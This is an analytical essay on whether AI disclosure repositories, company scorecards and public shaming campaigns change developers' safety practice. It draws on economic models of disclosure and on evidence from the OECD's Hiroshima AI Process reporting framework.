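# Does naming and ranking companies change AI safety practice? Evidence from disclosure repositories, scorecards and public shaming

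## Repositories, scorecards and public shaming: what each publishes

Companies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) publish a good deal about how they govern it, from formal policies to questionnaire answers. Some outside organisations collect this material in one place and leave readers to judge it. Others use it to grade and rank the companies, and a few watchdog groups publicise a single failing at one company. Most of these organisations hope that publicity will lead companies to govern AI better. Whether it does, and whether ranking achieves more than publication alone, are open questions.

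The case for ranking rests mostly on reputation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. They also argue that once one company has committed to a measure, a side-by-side comparison makes it harder for the others to call that measure impractical. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes such ratings, so they have a stake in whether ratings work.

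Ranking could instead make companies disclose less. Most graders depend at least partly on information that companies volunteer, and a company that expects a bad grade can stop volunteering it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, received reports from a smaller share of the companies it approached in 2025 than in 2024. Fear of a bad grade may have contributed to the drop, but companies can have other reasons to decline. Another drawback, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company may write strong commitments mainly for the sake of its reputation.

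### Practice and disclosure

That last possibility only makes sense if one separates practice from disclosure. Practice is what a company does internally, such as the tests it runs, the staff it assigns and the releases it delays. Disclosure is what the company publishes or reports about its practice, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, records whether a company reports a policy to ensure that a human oversees its AI systems. Suppose an insurer uses AI to sort claims and publishes a policy that an employee reviews every rejection. The insurer has disclosed a policy, but its practice depends on whether the employee opens the file, has time to disagree with the system, and has the authority to overrule it. If one clerk approves several hundred rejections in an afternoon, there is very little oversight despite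 the policy. A second insurer might employ careful reviewers but never publish anything about them. The report would group this insurer with companies that have no oversight, because it counts companies that say nothing about such a policy together with those that say they have none.

The same gap between documents and practice exists at the developers of the most advanced models. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer may manage risk better than its documents suggest, or may fail to do what it has promised. Their example of the second case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety documentation although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Without an independent audit, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a company's documents reflect how carefully it manages risk. A company can also raise its grade by writing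 better documents, so a higher grade is weak evidence that its practices have changed.

### The documents that companies publish

Much of what leading AI developers disclose about safety comes in two kinds of document. The first, a safety framework, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by that December. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as a model giving people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. It then commits the company to tighter security and stronger safeguards when tests suggest that a model is approaching the threshold. Nine of the twelve also set conditions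 for stopping a planned release.

A model card, or system card, accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Frameworks and cards are both forms of disclosure, but Stelling and colleagues treat frameworks as formal commitments to ongoing risk management, whereas a card may record only what the company did at one moment. Samadi (2026) notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that a developer can use such documents to make itself publicly answerable while the evidence that most influenced its decision stays inside the company.

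### Three uses of the same documents

A repository is a public collection of companies' own governance disclosures, published without scores, ranks or penalties. METR's *Published company policies*, the clearest example, gathers the safety frameworks that developers have released and keeps the earlier versions. For Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it holds nine versions of the company's policy, from 1.0, dated September 2023, to 3.4. A company can replace a policy on its own website, so anyone who wants to know what it used to promise needs the earlier text. METR warns that indexing a document does not mean endorsing it, and hopes that easier access will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

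The HAIP framework, the voluntary questionnaire of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, is a government-backed repository. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched it in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the current version is open to companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. The OECD publishes the answers in full and does not rank the companies.

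A scorecard is a published assessment in which outsiders grade or rank named companies against fixed criteria. The Transparency Index awards up to 100 points for disclosure. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index, a panel of experts gives developers letter grades. SaferAI gives percentage ratings that cover only the text of safety frameworks. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares companies on social goals, publishes the *Digital Inclusion Benchmark*. It ranks 200 large technology companies on their contribution to an inclusive digital society, with their treatment of AI as one of many criteria. The Alliance has presented the benchmark as a "race-to-the-top".

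Public shaming names one company for one specific failing, without a general ranking. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025), an article on the news site TechCrunch, covers a typical case. xAI had published a draft safety framework and set a deadline for the final version. It missed the deadline, and The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, pointed this out publicly.

### Four features on which schemes differ

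The labels "repository", "scorecard" and "public shaming" may matter less than four differences they obscure: whether a scheme names companies publicly, whether it grades them, whether a bad result has consequences, and whether anyone checks what the companies claim.

| Scheme | Names companies? | Grades or ranks them? | What follows from a bad result? | Who checks what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: HAIP framework | Yes | No | Nothing for weak answers; possible delisting for false or overdue ones | Staff check that the filing is complete |
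| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO: AICDI, a survey and dataset on corporate AI governance | To investors; public findings are mostly aggregate | Private scorecards for participants | Investors may raise it with the company | Analysts spot-check data against documents |
| METR: collection of safety policies | Yes | No | Nothing | Nobody assesses the content |
| Stanford CRFM: Transparency Index | Yes | Score from 0 to 100, and a rank | Publicity | Researchers score what companies disclose |
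| Future of Life Institute: FLI Index | Yes | Letter grades, listed in order | Publicity | Experts review evidence, mostly public |
| Stelling and colleagues: SaferAI's ratings | Yes | Percentage scores | Publicity | Researchers read the framework, not internal records |
| World Benchmarking Alliance: Digital Inclusion Benchmark | Yes | Rank among 200 | Investors and civil society groups press for change | The Alliance verifies its data before publication |
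| Campaigns against single companies | Yes, one at a time | No | Publicity about one failing | Outsiders can often check the failing themselves |

None of these schemes can fine anyone, unlike the disclosure laws that now cover some of the same documents, and their consequences are uneven. The World Benchmarking Alliance has the most organised follow-up. Its *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) describes a campaign it launched in September 2022 with 33 investors and 12 civil society groups, using the benchmark's findings to press technology companies on ethical AI.

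Even the HAIP framework has a sanction of sorts. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation may lose its listing if it goes more than a year without a new report, gives inaccurate information, or acts inconsistently with its report. The scheme still counts as non-punitive with respect to practice because it penalises only misreporting and lateness, so a company that truthfully reports doing very little stays listed.

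Verification is the weakest part of almost all these schemes. Organisations that file under the HAIP framework attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. AICDI goes further in one respect. A language model extracts only answers stated explicitly in companies' public documents, and analysts then spot-check at least a tenth of the sample. These steps guard against misreading the documents but do not test whether the documents are accurate.

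The graders also rely largely on what companies write about themselves. Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework describes a process, so a developer can earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it is too high to be useful. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in the 2026 edition of its index that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, although its president, Max Tegmark, told TIME in 2025 that the aim was to show "who is not just talking the talk, but who is also walking the walk". The index does include some evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word, notably AI models' scores on outside safety benchmarks, but those scores measure how a model behaves and reveal little about who inside the company can stop a release.

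Shaming campaigns have an easier task because they can choose failings that anyone can see, such as a missing document. Outsiders usually cannot see that a safety team is understaffed, so these campaigns lean towards failures of disclosure.

### How the categories mix

AICDI is the hardest scheme to classify. Fowler (2025), who directs responsible business at the Thomson Reuters Foundation, described it to investor relations staff as a free, voluntary survey that would let companies compare their progress and prepare for regulation. Participants privately receive scorecards that show their gaps, but the Foundation also shares the data with investors, who can use it to tell leaders from laggards. The public report gives results by sector and region and names companies mainly in case studies of good practice. Companies can be in the data without volunteering, because the Foundation built its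 dataset of 2,972 companies from public documents and then invited them to correct and supplement it.

Scorecards also draw on repositories and on each other. The FLI Index counts whether a developer has filed a report under the HAIP framework, so participation in an unranked scheme affects a company's grade. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence to assess safety frameworks, though FLI's own panel does the grading. Agreement between the two is therefore less informative than agreement between unconnected graders would be. FLI also publishes companies' full survey responses in an appendix, which serves as a small repository.

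A grader may also advise a company it grades. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and later scored that framework alongside the others, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. METR offers example frameworks and support to developers that want to write their own, but it does not grade companies.

METR's collection has come close to naming laggards. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the companies with a published framework and, under a separate heading, six organisations that had promised one but not yet delivered it. All six had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge that dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 and that some companies joined later. METR did not score or criticise the six, but its list contained enough for a news story. METR's comparison of the frameworks also includes a table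 of which policies contain which elements, and a reader could quickly make a crude league table by counting each company's entries.

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker rates each organisation on its published safety policy, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. A company that contributes to an unranked collection therefore cannot be sure its disclosures will stay unranked, because the collection's host cannot stop others from rating them elsewhere.

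## Why publication might change what a company does, with and without a ranking

Publishing a document gives a company a reason to run another safety test only if somebody reacts to the contents or the company learns something from writing it. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Management response independent evaluation* (2024) describes four ways benchmarks could change companies: competition for a high rank, learning, outside pressure on poor performers, and changes in public policy. Publication could also change a company by affecting its wider reputation with customers, staff and investors. Of these five, only competition for rank needs a ranking, although a ranking may strengthen some of the others.

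### Five mechanisms

Reputation affects a company through customers, job applicants and investors, who can compare its disclosures with its rivals' and take their money or labour elsewhere. The company improves its practice because it has lost some of them or expects to. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient notes might well compare two developers' answers about privacy incidents, but a teenager who wants help with homework will not. Reputation should therefore do most to improve companies that sell to large organisations, and to prevent failures that would hurt the buyer. It should do less to reduce risks that fall mainly on third parties, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, unless staff or investors care about them.

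Readers can make such comparisons without a ranking, but a ranking saves them a lot of work. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, hope that business customers will use HAIP reports to compare AI products. Few buyers will read several of these reports side by side, because the 24 reviewed in the paper ran from 9 to 60 pages and differed in scope. Some covered the whole company, while others mixed company policy with details of particular models.

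Competition for rank differs from concern for reputation because all companies can improve their reputations at once, but only one can rank first. Managers may care about their company's rank even if no customers look at it. This should influence companies with a close rival just above or below them, but have little effect on a company so far behind that no improvement it could realistically make would change its rank. It should also prompt a company to respond when a rival overtakes it, even if its own score hasn't changed. The World Benchmarking Alliance long described its work in these terms, but by 2024 it regarded the race to the top as "the least effective pathway for inducing change". It based that judgement on experience, not a controlled comparison.

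A company can learn from preparing a disclosure before anyone outside reads it. An employee filling in a questionnaire might be asked who has the authority to stop a release, and find out after asking colleagues that nobody does. Several participants in the HAIP framework told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. If the benefit comes from writing the answers down, the changes should happen while staff prepare the report and be largest the first time. A company that completed the questionnaire but never filed it should benefit too. Confidential incident reporting in aviation also relies on learning without public blame.

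Companies can also learn from each other's reports, provided some of them publish. We would then expect particular practices to spread from company to company, including to companies that read the reports without filing one. But the reports need to be detailed for this to work. Bogen and colleagues distinguish the internal documents that help a company find its risks from the public versions, which usually contain less. A company that worries about critics will probably cut the passages that a competitor's safety team could learn from.

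Most people will never open a repository, but an investor, journalist or campaign group may do it for them. The outsider picks a company, asks for a specific change and threatens a consequence for refusing, such as a hostile vote or a bad headline. Ordinary reputational pressure doesn't involve a direct demand or any follow-up. If the outsider's pressure works, companies should make the requested change after they are contacted, and they should change more than companies with equally poor disclosures that nobody contacted. A ranking helps campaigners choose targets, though a patient campaigner can also find them in an unranked collection.

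Finally, disclosures can inform lawmakers. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 Transparency Index as a "key resource" for deciding where companies should disclose more. On the index, developers had averaged 32% for disclosing where their data came from and 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks. Bommasani also helped create the index, so the report's use of it is weaker evidence of influence than a citation from someone uninvolved would be.

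A law can reach companies that never disclosed anything, which none of the other mechanisms does reliably. It also takes longer and changes many companies at once. Some companies that expect a law may disclose less, to avoid supplying evidence for a rule they dislike, while others may disclose more, hoping to make the rule seem unnecessary.

### Why silence might count as bad news

Most of these mechanisms depend on companies disclosing something informative, and the companies with the weakest practices have the least reason to do so. Two economists explained in 1981 why such companies might disclose anyway.

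*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may label it with the exact number, a minimum, or nothing, but may not lie. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, so the seller can't do better than give the exact number.

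Economists call this process unravelling. Among many companies, those with the best safety practices publish them. Readers then think less of the companies that stay silent, so the best of those gain by publishing too. This continues, without any penalty or ranking, until only the worst company is silent and everyone can infer that it is the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The salesman discloses everything if the buyer can tell when he is holding something back.

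Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, a result that Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, credit to the accounting scholar Verrecchia. Suppose that the quality of companies' safety practice is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that readers know this. Each company wants readers to rate it as highly as possible, and disclosing its true quality costs the equivalent of 10 points in staff time and legal review. Companies above some level *t* disclose, and the rest stay silent. Readers rate every silent company at *t*/2, the average of the silent group. A company exactly at *t* does equally well either way:

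*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Four-fifths of companies disclose, and readers rate the silent fifth at 10.

Now suppose that critics search whatever a company publishes for something embarrassing, and that the expected damage raises the total loss from disclosure to 40 points. The equation becomes *t* − 40 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 80, so only the top fifth disclose. Readers rate every other company at 40. A company whose true quality is 75 accepts a rating of 40 because disclosure would leave it with 35. If the loss rises to 50, no company discloses.

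Silence also reduces a company's incentive to improve its practice. Readers rate a silent company the same before and after a small improvement, so making one does nothing for its reputation. In the example, the fear of shaming removes this reputational incentive for almost every company between 20 and 80, except those close enough to 80 to cross it.

Public shaming can push companies towards disclosure or away from it, depending on what critics punish. If critics attack silence as well as disclosure, and a silent company loses 30 points as a result, the threshold falls back to 20. A campaign about a missing safety report makes silence more damaging, as does a scorecard that gives no points for missing information. Journalists who search a published report for awkward admissions make disclosure more damaging.

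### Why AI companies may stay silent anyway

In Grossman's model, the buyer of a box of apples can count them after opening it, and correctly assumes the worst if the seller leaves the label blank. Readers of AI companies' documents are less able to check what a company says or to judge what an omission means.

Readers may fail to notice what is missing. The HAIP framework has 39 open-ended questions, and Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations marked more than one of them "not applicable". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, even though the buyer remains suspicious of the rest. A reader with ten minutes for a very long system card is in roughly the buyer's position, and the developer is in the salesman's.

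A company may also be silent for innocent reasons. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives two. A company may keep quiet about how it protects its models from theft because the details would help thieves, and it may lack the authority to reveal information it has shared with governments or other companies. Another possibility is that the company has no results because it never ran the test. As long as some companies are silent for such reasons, readers can't assume the worst of every silent company, and those with bad results can hide among the others.

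If nobody checks companies' claims, a company can claim a good result without having one. Such claims soon stop impressing anyone, so a company with a real result gains little by publishing it.

AI disclosure has not unravelled. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities, which help to sell the product. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of whether their safeguards worked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers between 0% and 77% on their commitments to share test results. Either inattentive readers or costly disclosure could explain this pattern, so we cannot tell from it which assumption has failed.

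### How punishing half-truths can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell observed that environmental activists often react more angrily to a company that boasts of good deeds and turns out to have flaws than to a worse company that claims nothing. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for greenwash, while Exxon, long one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less of their attention. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's record without fully disclosing the bad, so as to create an overly positive image. By this definition, a company can greenwash even if each of its statements is true.

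In their model, a company has two activities. Each succeeds with probability *r*, which the public knows, and the manager learns each outcome with probability *θ*. The manager can report or withhold a known outcome but cannot lie. If the manager reports one success and omits the other activity, an activist investigates and punishes the company if the omitted activity turns out to be a hidden failure. The activist does not punish failure itself, and does not investigate or punish companies that report nothing.

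A manager who knows of one success and one failure can report both, report only the success (greenwash), or report nothing. Without a penalty, the manager always greenwashes. With a moderate penalty, the choice depends on the company's reputation, *r*. Companies with low *r* tend to report everything, those in the middle greenwash, and those with high *r* stay silent. Once the expected penalty exceeds the most that a company could gain by hiding a failure, no company greenwashes. The company then reports both results if *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*) and nothing if *r* is above it.

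For example, suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and a well-regarded company with *r* = 0.8 has a manager who learns each result only half the time. Its *r* is above the threshold of about 0.67, so the company stays silent. Reporting both results, a success and a failure, would give it a value of 1. Silence gives it about 1.27, because readers assume that such a good company probably doesn't know its results yet. The public therefore no longer hears about the success, which the company reported before the activist arrived.

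Lyon and Maxwell call such companies "uninformed greens". Their opposites, "informed browns", have poor reputations and know their own records well. They disclose more when the penalty rises. Readers already expect them to fail, so they lose little by admitting a failure and gain much by reporting a success.

If the manager of the same well-regarded company instead has a 90% chance of learning each result, the threshold rises to about 0.91 and the company discloses everything. Silence would then be worth only about 0.57, because few readers would believe that the manager doesn't know the result. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage environmental management systems, the internal procedures companies use to measure their impact. But managers in the model have no incentive to install one, because ignorance gives them an excuse for not disclosing. An AI developer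 could do the equivalent by not testing for a dangerous capability, so that it would have no result to withhold.

This is the main formal argument for collecting disclosures without penalties. A developer with a good reputation and patchy knowledge of its own models is the kind of company that would stop disclosing if critics attacked every omission. But the argument covers only disclosure, because the formal model takes the company's record as given and leaves the choice of better projects to later research. It also assumes that companies aren't penalized for silence, which is untrue when campaigners criticize them for missing documents. And pressure leads the companies with the worst expected records to disclose more, and these may be the ones the public most needs to hear from.

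Lyon and Maxwell cite evidence that fits this last point. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell read this as a response to closer scrutiny of the whole industry. However, a longer section may add good news without disclosing any more bad news.

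### The objection that nothing follows from disclosure

In the same model, every company with a mixed record publishes only its good results if there is no penalty, which is an argument against non-punitive schemes. Lyon and Maxwell describe a voluntary US Department of Energy register of greenhouse gas reductions, in which electricity companies could report single successful projects and leave out their total emissions. Kim and Lyon found that participants reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose, and that companies outside the register reduced theirs. Joining may not have caused the rise, because companies with rising emissions may have had the most to gain from looking green. But the case shows that companies can report accurate good news while their overall record gets worse.

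The broader objection is that publication may not give a company a motive to change. A developer that knows it tests too little, but has decided that more testing is not worth the delay, learns nothing from writing this down and can give a vague answer without consequences. Bogen and colleagues conclude that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risk thoroughly. The World Benchmarking Alliance similarly concedes that its own rankings depend on investors, campaigners and governments being willing to use them.

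Defenders of unranked reporting can answer that many companies fail through ignorance or disorganisation, which a questionnaire can help to fix. That seems plausible for an insurer installing its first AI system, but less so for a leading developer with a large safety staff, which probably knows what good testing looks like and worries more about falling behind a rival. The case for doing without penalties is therefore stronger for companies that adopt AI than for leading developers.

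According to Bogen and colleagues, participants objected when University of Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring HAIP reports. Companies would object whether a ranking was going to discourage them from reporting or make them do more work.

### When graders can measure only part of the job

Penalties and rewards also create a problem because they depend on what a grader can measure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safer by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics that do little for actual safety. A company may do this cynically, but an honest one can also do it unintentionally.

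*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding one task can draw effort away from others. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. A sensible worker divides limited time and attention so that an extra hour brings the same reward on every task. If the employer starts paying a bonus for one task, the worker moves hours to it from the others. When the unmeasured tasks are important enough, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer has a good measure of the one task. More generally, the harder it is to measure some of the work, the weaker the incentives should be on the rest.

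Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever is on the test. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was found in 1989 to have given her geography students test answers to raise her own rating.

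A scorecard rewards the work that graders can see. Suppose a safety team has 1,000 hours before a release and splits them equally between testing the model and documenting the tests. If a grader scores only the documents and the team moves 200 hours from testing to writing, the grade goes up while testing time falls by 40%. Hospitals and law schools have found similar ways to improve their published results without improving what they do.

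The argument depends on documentation and testing competing for the same hours. If writing up a test exposes its flaws, rewarding either task helps the other. People who expect companies to learn from questionnaires are assuming this. A company can also separate the tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable work to one employee and the rest to another. A developer could hire dedicated writers so that its testers don't have to do the documentation. That would protect the testing, but the people answering the questionnaires would no longer be the ones who could learn from doing so.

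Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning gives some further support to unranked repositories, because a weak incentive across all of a company's safety work may do less damage than a strong incentive on only part of it. But a fixed wage suits employees who would do a decent job without a bonus, and likewise an unranked repository suits companies that would do decent safety work without a ranking.

### What each mechanism predicts

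Several of these mechanisms could raise a company's score, so a higher score alone is not enough to identify which one caused it. The mechanisms differ more in which companies change and when.

| Mechanism | Needs a ranking? | What an observer should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | No, but it eases comparison | Companies improve most on risks that their customers, staff or investors care about | Customers, applicants and investors ignore the disclosures |
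| Competition for rank | Yes | Companies with close rivals improve most, and react when overtaken | Companies improve just as much when nobody publishes their rank |
| Learning by writing answers down | No, nor publication | Companies make changes while preparing their first report | Nothing changes until outsiders read the report |
| Learning from peers | No | Specific practices spread, including to companies that never file | Companies can't name anything they copied |
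| Pressure by third parties | No, but it helps in choosing targets | Changes follow contact and match the demand | Similar companies that nobody contacted change as much |
| Better-informed lawmaking | No | All companies under a new rule change together, including silent ones | Lawmakers would have written the same rule without the data |
| Silence from fear of criticism | No | Reputable companies publish less after critics attack selective disclosure | Their reports stay as detailed as before |
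| Effort moving to measured work | No, but scores make it stronger | Scored items improve while unscored work gets worse | Scored and unscored work improve together |

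## What companies say after filing in repositories that do not rank

If companies learn from writing their answers, the people who wrote them should be able to say what changed. Researchers questioned some of the organisations that filed under the HAIP framework, and many said that preparing a report had helped their departments work together. The published findings, however, include no example of a safety test, staffing decision or delayed release that resulted. AICDI covers far more companies, but it has measured their disclosures only once, so it cannot yet show any change.

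### What goes into a HAIP report

The questionnaire follows a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries adopted in 2023, which lists 11 actions. The first version, as Bogen and colleagues describe it, had between two and eight questions in each of seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- publishing information about the capabilities and limits of AI systems
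- internal governance and the handling of incidents
- telling people when content comes from an AI, for example with watermarks
- research and investment in safety
- wider benefits to society, such as uses in health or education

A developer of leading models and a consultancy with fewer than ten staff answered the same questions. Many were of the form "Does your organization do X?", which made it easy to answer yes without elaborating. On privacy, companies mostly said they had policies but gave little detail about how they kept personal information out of training data or stopped a model from revealing it.

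Any organisation may file if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a related intergovernmental body), or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026 this rule still excluded organisations based in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Nigeria.

Each organisation vouches for its own answers, and outsiders do not check them. The OECD now states beside the filings that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication, and that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. Its rules allow staff to ask for supporting information that stays private. But without routine checks, the OECD would probably need someone else to notice if an organisation's conduct contradicted its report.

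### From the pilot to version 2.0

The G7 governments asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary by Italy's G7 presidency. The OECD opened the scheme to all eligible organisations on 7 February 2025. It published the first 19 reports in April and had 25 by the end of the year.

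That was not many for a scheme backed by the G7. The French business magazine Alliancy called the record modest in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* ("Hiroshima AI is still looking for speakers to become a global standard", 2026). The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, partly to attract smaller companies. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI now answer slightly different questions. The new version adds questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text.

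By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports (25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026) from 44 organisations. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from 2025 had filed again. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, were all past the twelve-month limit for renewal. One of the nine was TELUS Digital, whose parent company did file again.

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire, but only 20 of them appear in the November list. The missing organisations include Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando, as well as five first-year filers that had pledged to return, among them Amazon and SoftBank. The pledges had no deadline. The OECD invited organisations to file by 1 September to be included in its next review, and its *Inside AI risk management* (2026) now gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off. The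 five first-year filers are nonetheless overdue, because organisations must report every year. Anthropic filed although it was not on the published list of pledges.

Whether a company files seems to depend a good deal on whether a government or trade body nearby is encouraging companies to take part. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japanese organisations. None came from France that year, but in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, ten of the 35 reports were French. They came from organisations as different as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and the legal technology company Jus Mundi. If local encouragement does explain much of the filing, we should be careful about treating a report as a sign that a company takes safety unusually seriously.

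Some developers of the most capable models have not filed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have filed twice, but Meta, which helped design the questionnaire, has never filed, and neither has xAI or any Chinese developer. The scheme itself does not rank companies, but the FLI Index gives developers credit for filing.

### What filers told researchers

Three Japanese academics, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, carried out the main interviews with participants for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), and the OECD later published a summary of the interviews on its website. They approached all 19 organisations that had filed by the end of April 2025, and 11 (58%) agreed to talk. Seven were Japanese and four were American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). The eight that did not take part included Anthropic and every filer from Canada, Germany, Israel,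 Romania and South Korea.

The interviews took about 30 to 45 minutes per company, and some sessions covered more than one company. The academics usually spoke to one or two people who had drafted the report, though in a few cases they reached only somebody at the company's Japanese branch. Interviewees spoke for themselves, not officially for their employers, and the academics promised them anonymity, both of which should have made it easier to speak candidly.

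Companies gave very different reasons for filing. Some wrote for the OECD and the G7, to show that they followed emerging international norms. Others wrote for ministries whose future rules they hoped to influence. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for clients who wanted to know how the companies test their models. Others wrote for the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs. Many also mentioned a benefit inside the company, because several departments had to agree on an answer to complete the questionnaire.

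The amount of work varied too. Some companies mainly rearranged material they had already published, while others had to collect new information and write new internal documents. This matters for the theory that companies learn by writing things down, because a company is more likely to discover a gap when it has to ask five departments who handles an AI incident than when it pastes in its existing policies. Ema and colleagues do not report whether the companies that did more new work were also the ones that felt they had benefited, which would have been a useful test even with eleven cases.

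Several Japanese companies described the internal coordination as a significant challenge, so it appears in the interviews as both a burden and a benefit. It is hard to tell whether departments kept working together after finishing the report or were simply relieved that it was over.

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary of the first 19 reports, also said that participants had found the exercise valuable for coordination, comparing themselves with others and clarifying who was responsible for what. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, written after the twentieth report came in, called the internal value "unexpected". Neither gives how many participants said so. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* repeats the point as evidence that the scheme builds capacity inside organisations, and refers readers to the OECD's full report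 for details. These statements are not separate findings, because they all go back to the same small group of filers.

A joint study from January 2026 by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations, drew on a wider range of evidence. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had designed the scheme or worked at large developers and users of AI. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the survey has no response rate, and the respondents can't be treated as representative of any larger population. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

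The Brookings study also found that reporting could help a company clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. It claims only that organisations "may" gain these benefits, and suggests that the benefits vary with size and experience. Reporting might push a company with immature processes to improve them, but might only prompt a company with a sophisticated system to reflect on it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon Web Services, though the study is fairly critical of what the companies wrote.

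### Whether any practice changed

Clearer roles could change safety practice. If an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw now knows whom to call, and that person knows they can stop the release, the company is safer. But a company could also report "clarified roles" if its legal department had only learned the name of someone on the safety team. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which role became clearer, in which company, and what the person in that role did differently afterwards.

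These findings include no case of a company adding a test, hiring or moving staff, changing who could approve a release, or delaying a release because it had filed a report. Such changes may have happened without being recorded. Half-hour interviews with a promise of anonymity were unlikely to produce a documented case. The sample questions that Ema and colleagues published cover the framework's benefits and weaknesses, whether answers can be verified, and the incentives to take part, but not what the company had done differently since filing.

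Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents whose organisations had filed whether completing the questionnaire had encouraged them to change any internal policies. Respondents could answer yes, maybe or no, and those who answered yes could elaborate. The published study gives no tally of the answers and quotes no examples. Even a tally would cover very few people, since only 24 organisations had filed by then. The question was also about policies, and a company can change a policy without changing what its engineers do.

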